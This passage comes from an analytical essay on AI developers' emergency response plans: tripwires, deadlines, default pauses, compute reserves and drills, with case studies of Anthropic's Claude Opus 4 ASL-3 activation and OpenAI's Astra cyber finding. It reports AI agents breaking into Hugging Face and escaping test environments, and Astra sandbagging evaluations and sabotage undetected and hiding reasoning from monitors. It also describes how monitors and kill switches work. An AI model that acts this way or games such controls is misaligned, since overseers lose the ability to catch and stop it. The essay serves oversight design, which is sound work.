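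The April effort was large, but Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The July incidents happened in an outside organisation's test environment. A response plan should therefore state which systems need protection as well as how many people will protect them.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports, when Amodei announced on 30 November that it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says gave it six more weeks to make the changes. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*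 (2026), so the delay freed only some of the company's researchers and chips.

Neither set of transfers seems to have followed a list agreed beforehand. Anthropic acted early in both cases, but its leaders chose at the time whom to move and for how long. Anthropic's real-time classifier for detecting escapes from test environments and OpenAI's 30-minute alerts both came after the incidents that showed a need for them. The ASL-3 protections were the clearest case of preparation. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic had also arranged an outside evaluation by METR in October, before it announced the delay.

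Improvising worked tolerably well for a rich company whose leaders wanted to act and had months to do so. It would be much less reliable if the leaders didn't want to act or had only days.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has a way to get resources for safety work before a warning comes. Since February 2026 its policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most of them with deadlines. Some safety work needs many departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities, so Anthropic hopes that public deadlines will act as a "forcing function". The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees can read the complete version. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", so there is someone to ask when a project has too few people.

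Anthropic grades its own progress. In April it reported launching two ambitious security research projects, which it calls "moonshots", and finishing an internal report on data retention. As of 19 October, its main goals had the following status.

| Goal | Deadline | Anthropic's own grading |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the security moonshots | 15 May, later moved to 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
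| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Achieved, as announced on 8 July |
| Keeping Claude in line with its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated testing of safeguards that beats outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Achieved early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
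| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, and expanded |

The automated testing could reduce the resources needed to respond to future warnings. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers for a reward. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. These are the company's own results for one kind of safeguard, so they don't show that the system would do as well against others.

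The moonshots' missed deadline shows that the Roadmap can't guarantee a project its resources. In May Anthropic moved people and other resources from the moonshots to the broader security improvements, because it expected more benefit from them. That may well have been the right decision, but it means one safety project lost resources to another. The Roadmap sets results and dates, which Anthropic calls public goals, not hard commitments. A manager who wants the engineers back can therefore take them if the company is willing to explain a late project. That explanation at least has to be public, whereas Superalignment's quarterly budget never required a public explanation.

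### A reserve for the invented company

Suppose the company in the Friday example owns 20,000 chips and values each at $2 an hour. All the figures are invented. Its response plan calls for 500 chips to repeat the tests for a week and 1,000 to build safeguards for eight weeks. The new model will run on 4,000 chips for its first, limited group of users, and the company assumes that monitoring the model takes a fifth as much computing power as running it, or 800 chips. The plan therefore needs at most 2,300 chips at once, 11.5% of the total.

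It also needs 30 engineers for eight weeks, at $10,000 a week each, and an outside tester.

| Item | Preparation, each year | Released by each warning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | – | $0.17 million |
| Building safeguards | – | $2.69 million |
| Monitoring for eight weeks | – | $2.15 million |
| Engineers, with a week's practice a year | $0.30 million | $2.40 million |
| Outside tester | $0.50 million | $1.00 million |
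| Keeping 2,300 chips available | $4.03 million | – |
| Total | $4.83 million | $8.41 million |

The $4.03 million estimate is based on researchers using the reserved chips for interruptible work, with the chips losing a tenth of their value. Leaving the chips idle all year would cost about $40 million, nearly five times as much as responding to a warning.

Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much delay it prevents. An earlier version of this example assumed that each week of delay cost $5 million. If the reserve cut the time needed to build safeguards from 26 weeks to eight, it would save $90 million whenever a warning held up a launch. The yearly preparation would then pay for itself if the chance of such a warning was above about 5% a year. If the reserve saved only nine weeks, the threshold would be about 11%. These figures leave out any harm the safeguards prevent.

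The monitoring estimate will go out of date first. If the model becomes popular and needs 16,000 chips, monitoring it will take 3,200, more than the original reserve. The company should therefore set the monitoring budget as a share of the chips used to run the model, and the testing budget as a fixed number of chip-hours.

The company also needs to plan for more than one warning. If warnings arrive independently and average two a year, about $34 million would fund four responses, which would be enough in roughly 95% of years. Staff could also run short, because there would be about a one in four chance of a second warning during the eight weeks of the first response, when all 30 engineers would already be busy. The company should have a second transfer list for that case, and if it can't staff both responses, it should hold back the second model until it can.

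## Time limits, default actions and rehearsal

The hypothetical company has engineers and chips in reserve, but it can't use them until somebody decides to. The launch will go ahead without a further decision, just as a training run continues overnight while managers argue about it. So people who want the work to continue can get their way by prolonging the argument.

A response plan therefore needs both a time limit and a default action, which is what happens if the decision owner hasn't decided by the deadline. With only a time limit, the company would still launch on Tuesday if nobody made the decision due on Saturday. If the default is to postpone, the people who want to launch have a reason to get the question settled quickly. But the company will sometimes stop harmless work only because people were slow to decide.

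### Repair it in time or shut down

American nuclear plants already work this way. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set "limiting conditions for operation", the requirements for what equipment must work while the reactor is running. If the equipment fails, operators have a fixed "completion time" to restore it, and if they miss that deadline they must shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model specifications, such as *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021), but only the version in a plant's own licence is legally binding.

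One example is the containment spray, which cools the building around the reactor after an accident. It has two separate sets of pumps and pipes, called trains. If one train failed, operators had 72 hours to restore it under the model text for plants built by Combustion Engineering, according to an NRC notice.

If both trains fail and the specification has no instruction for that, a general rule applies. In an older NRC text, it requires the plant to reach hot standby within one hour, hot shutdown within the next six and cold shutdown within the following 30. In hot standby the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot, and by cold shutdown the cooling water is below boiling point. If operators discovered the failure at eight on Monday morning, they would have to reach these stages by nine, three that afternoon and nine on Tuesday evening. A draft from TSTF, a nuclear industry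 task force, quotes newer wording that allows an hour to begin and seven hours to reach the first stage.

AI companies could copy several features of these rules. The general rule covers failures that nobody planned for. The time allowed for repairs runs from the moment of discovery, so operators can't gain time by debating what they have found. Operators can also halt a shutdown once they have fixed enough equipment to meet the specification.

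A time limit may still turn out to be too strict. The notice about containment sprays proposed extending the 72 hours to seven days, and offered plants a model safety evaluation to support the change. An engineer who thinks 72 hours is too short can argue for a longer limit through that process, but can't grant an extension when time is about to run out and a pump is still under repair.

The comparison is weaker on evidence and enforcement. Operators can usually find out whether a pump works, whereas evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability. The NRC can enforce a licence, while an AI company mostly enforces its own plan.

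### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a much shorter time limit of 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within the 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

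An inconclusive answer therefore leads to a pause. This matters because staff investigating an alarm at night may well have nothing more definite after half an hour.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, can take another 35 seconds to stop the model. An agent that acted every five seconds could take more than 700 actions in those 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

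The real delay could be longer, because the August post sets no target for how soon the monitoring system must notice the activity. It could also be much shorter. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), reports that the monitor can either raise an alert or pause a task directly, depending on the risk. 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that work also stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI doesn't allow those models live internet access, so staff have little to discuss before stopping one that has gained it.

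The original rule depended more on people. Nolan's account describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August text leaves it to the teams, and Fortune (2026) describes the same procedure. If nobody answered the alert, the activity might have continued. Alerting three teams makes that less likely, but each could assume another was dealing with it. On 2 September OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026).

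OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the November system, which makes it easier to carry out a stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop instruction withdraws that permission, so the researcher's program can't get any more output from the model, though the rest of it may keep running. The stop takes effect after a 35-second delay because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

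Control Room also has a default action. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. An ordinary fault can therefore interrupt research that has nothing wrong with it, but disabling Control Room doesn't help anyone who wants to keep a model running.

OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number of false alerts that led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff usually settle an alert within five minutes or often miss the deadline. OpenAI says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, but it did not say how much of its total computing power that covers,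 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Making the case before training continues

Under the 30-minute rule, people who want to continue must show that an alarm is false. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that they should have to make a case even without an alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run (in which a model learns by trial and error) can continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

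When evidence is thin, a tripwire and a safety case can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model had failed all five attempts to break into a simulated network. If the company relied only on a tripwire set off by a successful break-in, training would continue. If it required a safety case, its researchers would have to argue that five failures were enough to show the model was safe, which would be hard because a dangerous model can easily fail five times in a row. Under that requirement, an unfinished test or a shortage of evaluators would also count against continuing.

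OpenAI's guidelines, as Mowshowitz outlines them, include "pre-mortems", in which staff describe how a run might go wrong and record their disagreements. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist give approval. The company must be able to pause a run or roll it back, and must escalate its response as incidents get worse. Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He thinks the list is a good target, but doubts that meeting all of it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

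OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But according to Raj, by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The value of this rule depends on how often the approvers refuse approval.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can do this job and argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let the work continue. The company might then continue dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Westover also thinks that waiting until a particular model looks dangerous may leave too little time to stop.

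Westover mainly discusses cases for deploying a model, which outside auditors would check. Requiring a case before training continues should catch some problems earlier, though it does little about his worry that someone could steal a company's research. His point about judgement is harder to answer. If nobody can make a convincing case, reviewers should refuse and the work should stop, but reviewers who depend on the company for their jobs may lower their standards instead. Before the run begins, a company could at least write down the evidence it requires, and it could report every refusal to the board. If reviewers have approved a hundred cases and refused none, the board should probably look at some of those cases itself.

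### How much to stop

A company whose only possible response is to stop everything will hesitate to use it. It should have several responses ready and choose according to how the harm might happen. The invented company could use these four:

| Response | When to use it | What can continue | When to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict tools | The model tried to reach a system outside its task | Work that needs no tools | Engineers have closed the route, and a red team can't reopen it |
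| Limit release | Evaluators can't rule out that users could do serious harm | Training, and use by vetted testers | Safeguards withstand two weeks of red teaming |
| Hold one training run | More training could strengthen a dangerous ability or tendency | Smaller runs and other models | Investigators know the cause, and a small run with the correction shows no recurrence |
| Stop all training of the most capable models | Other runs may share the fault, or monitoring has failed | Safety tests in isolated systems | Each run passes its own review, and runs restart one at a time |

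The company does not have to use the responses in this order. If monitoring has failed everywhere, it should start with the last one. If it starts with a milder response, it should set a date for checking the resumption criteria, and move to a stronger response if the problem is spreading. The restriction should stay in force until the criteria are met, even if the date passes.

OpenAI used versions of all four in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. That order is sensible, and other companies could write it into their plans. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for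 long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It developed new tests based on those failures, monitored whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. In September it paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

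A technical condition such as "no internet access" is fairly easy to check, but the condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI said in its August post that it would establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but did not say how much would be enough. A company that leaves the amount open will have to choose it later, when every week of waiting is expensive.

### A complete tripwire sheet

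The invented company can put its plan for cyberattack capability on one page. This is its first draft:

| Item | What the company has agreed |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any result other than sixty failures in sixty attempts to break into simulated company networks, including an unfinished test |
| Finding | The safety officer signs "ruled out" or "not ruled out" |
| Decision owner | Chief executive |
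| Deputy | Head of security, if the chief executive can't be reached |
| Resources | 500 chips for a week of tests; 1,000 chips and 30 engineers for eight weeks of work on safeguards; 800 chips for monitoring; an outside tester on retainer |
| Deadlines | Chips within an hour of the trigger, engineers by the next morning, and a decision within 24 hours of the signed finding |
| Default action | Postpone the launch, remove the model's tools and restrict access to its weights |
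| Resumption criteria | Either sixty failures in a row, or safeguards that withstand two weeks of red teaming; the safety officer and the chair of the board committee must both sign |
| Later check | An outside reviewer examines the records within three weeks |

The sheet looks finished, since it has a named person or a number for nearly everything. A month before the launch, the company holds an afternoon rehearsal in which the people named on the sheet sit around a table and act out the Friday warning. The organiser adds two complications: the chief executive is on a plane, and the product lead disputes the result.

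### What the drill exposes

The head of evaluations reports the two successes at four o'clock. The product lead replies that somebody had left default passwords on two of the simulated networks, so the successes mean nothing. Checking this would take until six on Monday evening, and the safety officer doesn't want to sign a finding that may be wrong. The 24-hour limit for the decision starts only when she signs. If she signs on Monday evening, the plan allows the decision to come as late as six on Tuesday, eight hours after the launch.

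The company changes the deadline so that the 24 hours start when the evaluators send their report, much as a nuclear plant's time limit starts at discovery. A disputed result counts as "not ruled out" until somebody resolves the dispute. The decision is now due at 4 p.m. on Saturday.

The head of security is the deputy, but he waits because he doesn't want to take over too early and have to explain himself on Saturday. The chief executive's assistant thinks the plane has wireless internet and the chief executive may answer soon. The group agrees that the decision passes to the deputy after one hour without a reply, and to the head of evaluations after another hour. The chief executive can change the response when he lands, but he still needs both signatures to approve the release.

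The organiser then asks what would happen if nobody decided. Under the default on the sheet, which everybody agreed to, the launch is postponed. An engineer points out that the release software will publish the model at ten on Tuesday unless someone cancels the job, and that only two people in the product department can do so, neither of whom is on the sheet. The company changes the software to require approval codes from the safety officer and the committee chair, so that a missing code blocks the launch.

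The argument about resumption takes longest. The product lead assumes that sixty new failures would be enough and that Friday's two successes would no longer count. But if the company could keep repeating the set of sixty attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 38% chance of producing at least one set with no successes in ten tries. The evaluators therefore insist on counting every valid attempt. With two successes already recorded, ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence would take 124 attempts in total, so they would need 119 more failures and no more successes. If the passwords really were a mistake, the evaluators can discard the attempts on those two networks, but they must discard any failures there too.

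A drill like this takes an afternoon and catches unclear wording, but it can't show how people would behave with a real launch at stake. The company should also phone the deputies unannounced on a weekend, and have engineers cancel a dummy launch to check that the cancellation works. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, provided for safety drills to test the company's response to an emergency. More recently, OpenAI has described having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet or escape other security boundaries. These attempts test the technical barriers well, but they don't test whether executives will answer a call.

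### False alarms and tired staff

Even a well-rehearsed team may stop responding properly if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 jobs a day and one of them is dangerous. Even a detector that catches 99% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones would produce about 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours of staff time a day. People who dismiss that many false alarms are likely to give the next alarm less attention.

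A second, slower check by automated investigators can help. If it removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would see about six alarms a day, and roughly one would be real. This is the reason for having several stages, as OpenAI does. The second check would use more computing power, and the two stages together would miss about 6% of dangerous jobs, compared with 1% for the first detector alone.

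OpenAI's default limits some of the danger from overworked staff. If five alarms arrive together and the team can clear only three in half an hour, it should pause the other two jobs. But unnecessary pauses annoy research teams, and staff may start to call alarms false when they are only probably false. To detect this, the company could have someone outside the team re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms each week, and it could plant a few realistic test alarms. If staff wrongly dismissed two out of ten test alarms, managers would know there was a problem before a real alarm exposed it.

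A tripwire that delays launches will go off far less often than an alert threshold, but each false alarm will be more expensive and more people will remember it. After two or three, executives will want to raise the tripwire's threshold, and they may be right. The company should let them propose a change only when no warning is open, and should require the same independent written approval as for changing an alert threshold. The old threshold should apply until the change is approved, even if everyone expects it to change next month.

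## Two thresholds treated as reached

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 each had to act on a real version of the Friday report. Neither company could show that its new model was below a dangerous threshold, and each strengthened its protections without waiting for proof that the model was above it. Anthropic had been preparing its protections for at least seven months, while OpenAI still had to work out what some of its protections should be.

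### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

A model reached Anthropic's threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could keep its ordinary protections only if staff made a convincing case that the model was well below this threshold.

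Staff had to describe how attackers would most likely proceed and which steps a model might help them with. They then needed tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to use a version without refusal training, because an attacker might get past the refusals or steal the weights. The testers also needed enough resources to stand in for a realistic attacker. Staff had to forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round of tests. If they couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

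Anthropic couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4, but it didn't conclude that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. Anthropic had allowed for this in a footnote to its policy, which described a period, possibly a long one, when models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the danger.

The policy already listed what the stronger protections, ASL-3, had to achieve. Red teams had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and the company had to find and repair any breach quickly. The security standard required protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees, and Anthropic expected that meeting it would take roughly 5–10% of its workforce. Because the company had started work on these protections early, it could activate ASL-3 when it released Opus 4 on 22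 May 2025.

Anthropic also had a plan in case the safeguards weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as using a less capable model for dangerous subjects. If those measures failed, the company would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it couldn't protect them. It also promised to rehearse for emergencies, including a pause in training.

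The same two people made the final decisions. They had to share these decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but didn't need either body's approval.

### The policy change of 14 May

Version 2.2, which took effect only eight days before the activation, narrowed the security standard's coverage of theft by employees. Anthropic still had to guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. The terms are misleading because they refer to access, not skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

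Anthropic was probably already testing Opus 4 when it relaxed a standard that was about to apply to the model. If a company can lower a requirement just before having to meet it, the requirement gives outsiders little assurance. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also help change the standard and then help decide whether the company had met it.

The change may also have weakened the protection against outsiders. Organised criminals remained within the standard's scope, but one of the easier ways for them to reach the weights would be to bribe an employee with access or take over the employee's account. Controls that stop employees with access from copying the weights also make their accounts less useful to a thief. How much the change mattered depends on how many people could get access, which the policy does not state.

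The narrower standard is defensible because the threshold was about people with basic technical training, few of whom could recruit someone inside Anthropic. Protecting the weights against every employee who works with them is also much harder than protecting them against the rest of the staff, and may belong with the next level of security. Anthropic promised to strengthen its insider protections further as it prepared for higher levels.

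That case would have been more convincing six months earlier. Under the rule suggested for the invented company, which bars changes while a warning is open, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4 or delay the release. It could then have adopted the new one for later models. The change makes it harder to say that Anthropic met the standard it had set in advance. It doesn't make the whole activation a sham, because neither the classifiers nor most of the other ASL-3 protections depended on it.

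### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had less time. It had long expected its models to improve at cyberattacks and had been planning as though each new one could reach "High", the lower of its two thresholds. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. Six months later, a few days of results from testing Astra raised the possibility that the model had reached "Critical".

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that use them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out this level. According to the announcement, the company reached this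 conclusion the night before, but OpenAI's later posts date the conclusion to 7 August.

Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The framework also has a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's announcements do not name the person who decided or describe the group's advice.

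| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did | What was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls, and extended monitoring | Safeguards for High, and some new controls following the Hugging Face incident |
| 18 August | The finding was still preliminary | Kept many Astra workloads paused while moving them to safer systems | Secure systems for some of the work |
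| 1 September | Astra had reached Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Retrained refusals, new monitors and limits on access |
| 3 September | The same | Began the release | A small group approved for advanced cyber work |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Training and tests that already met the new security requirements could continue, while the rest had to wait for stronger isolation from the internet and other internal systems. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused.

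The company also expanded its monitoring. It already required monitoring when models as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in everyday work by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model, required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then limited access for an initial period.

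It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI had begun tightening its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, which also led to the two-week pause in some of its training. The clearest effect of the 7 August finding is that OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, because OpenAI gives the finding as the reason.

### The evidence for Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But some of the flaws were old enough for Astra to have read about them in training. In one test, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered another published flaw and used that.

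OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

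Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, were less conclusive. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges Astra solved included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

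The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gives details of successes against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two targets were not many, and pointed to Irregular's results, to stay below Critical. It chose the more cautious reading, even though a finding of Critical brought more work and scrutiny. This is some evidence that the company took its threshold seriously.

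### Release after 27 days

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first finding. Its decision depended mainly on its own tests of the safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and account checks to catch what the model doesn't refuse. Still, the refusals alone could not have justified the release.

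OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack nearby systems when its task was extremely difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also pointed to evidence that models can recognise when somebody is testing them.

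OpenAI had extended monitoring as soon as it received the warning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in ordinary tests, so the company was relying more on the model's good behaviour and less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

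OpenAI limited the release. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it in the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced cyber requests, such as those for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show an attacker can use a flaw), according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work.

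These limits hinder defenders, who use many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitors could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. But the staged release let OpenAI sell the model for ordinary work without offering everyone its most dangerous abilities.

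### What the framework required

The April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the High standard in some detail but contains no Critical one. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

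OpenAI had nearly 16 months to do so before the Astra finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI said its upcoming models had made clear the need for "a broader approach" that would extend beyond the existing framework. This was candid, but it meant OpenAI was deciding about Astra under rules it already considered inadequate.

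Whether OpenAI broke those rules depends on how one reads them. On 7 August it had found only that it could not rule out Critical, and its framework, unlike Anthropic's policy, doesn't state that such a finding counts as crossing the threshold. By 1 September, when it confirmed the level, it had written new security requirements and specified that its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. If the instruction to halt applied only once OpenAI confirmed the level, it had specified its safeguards by then.

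On a stricter reading, the precaution should have started with the warning, because the framework also calls for extreme caution with models forecast to reach Critical. Some work on Astra continued while the company was still defining its controls. It is also unclear whether the September post amounts to a standard. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" serious misuse, but gave no failure rate that would have stopped the release.

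Zach Stein-Perlman had identified this weakness more than a year earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He thought the new version was better organised, but noted that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so he didn't consider it much of a commitment. Without a specified level, a company can end its own halt by writing a standard it already meets.

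Anthropic had a similar gap one level higher. In May 2025 it had not yet described the ASL-4 protections it expected to need for models able to help national weapons programmes. It was better prepared than OpenAI partly because its model had set off a warning at a level for which it had already written down the safeguards.

### Preparation, cost and outside evidence

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
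|---|---|---|
| Lead time | At least seven months between publishing its planned safeguards and activating them | Six months between its first High model and the Astra finding |
| Safeguards | Standard in writing, protections built before release | High safeguards in place, Critical controls defined after the finding |
| Known costs | Roughly 5–10% of employees expected to work on security | Paused research, a delayed release, more monitoring and blocked defensive work |
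| Evidence for outsiders | A promise to publish key material, with sensitive details removed | A detailed system card that includes Irregular's results |

The two cases differed less in lead time than in preparation. OpenAI could have used the six months after February to write a Critical standard, and much of the engineering would have been the same whichever model needed it. Instead, it did much of that work while research was paused, and described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also given safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework than in its first one.

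OpenAI did have a harder problem in one respect, because a model that is good at cyberattacks could do harm during its own training, before any customer has used it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has to get access to the model or steal it, so a developer can reduce much of that danger by delaying the release. OpenAI therefore had to secure work that was already running, while Anthropic mainly had to have its protections ready by launch.

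The costs are harder to compare. Anthropic spread much of its spending over the months before the warning, which makes it less visible. OpenAI's costs were concentrated in a few weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning delayed the release by a month or only a few days.

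### Do these cases show that tripwires work?

The two cases show that a tripwire can start a response on incomplete evidence. Anthropic accepted restrictions it might not have needed, and OpenAI interrupted research and limited a product. Both companies could have asked for another month of tests and released their models in the meantime. The officials in Bailey's account of famine warnings often failed to act on similarly incomplete evidence.

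It is much less clear that the responses were good enough. In both cases, the company set the threshold, interpreted the result and decided whether its own safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic adjusted one of its requirements eight days before activation, and OpenAI wrote some of its requirements after the finding. Irregular gave outsiders an independent view of what Astra could do, but it had no say in whether OpenAI could release the model.

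We also can't use these two responses to estimate how often companies respond when they should, because outsiders learned of the warnings from the companies' own announcements. If another developer had seen similar results and decided that its model was just below the threshold, the public would probably have seen an ordinary launch.

A company could give outsiders better evidence about its safeguards by letting an outside tester try to bypass them, and agreeing with the tester on a pass mark before the tests begin. In Astra's case, OpenAI and Irregular could have agreed in early August on how many successful attempts would postpone the release. Irregular could then have published the count, even if it was unfavorable to OpenAI.

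## Pauses made after incidents or by choice

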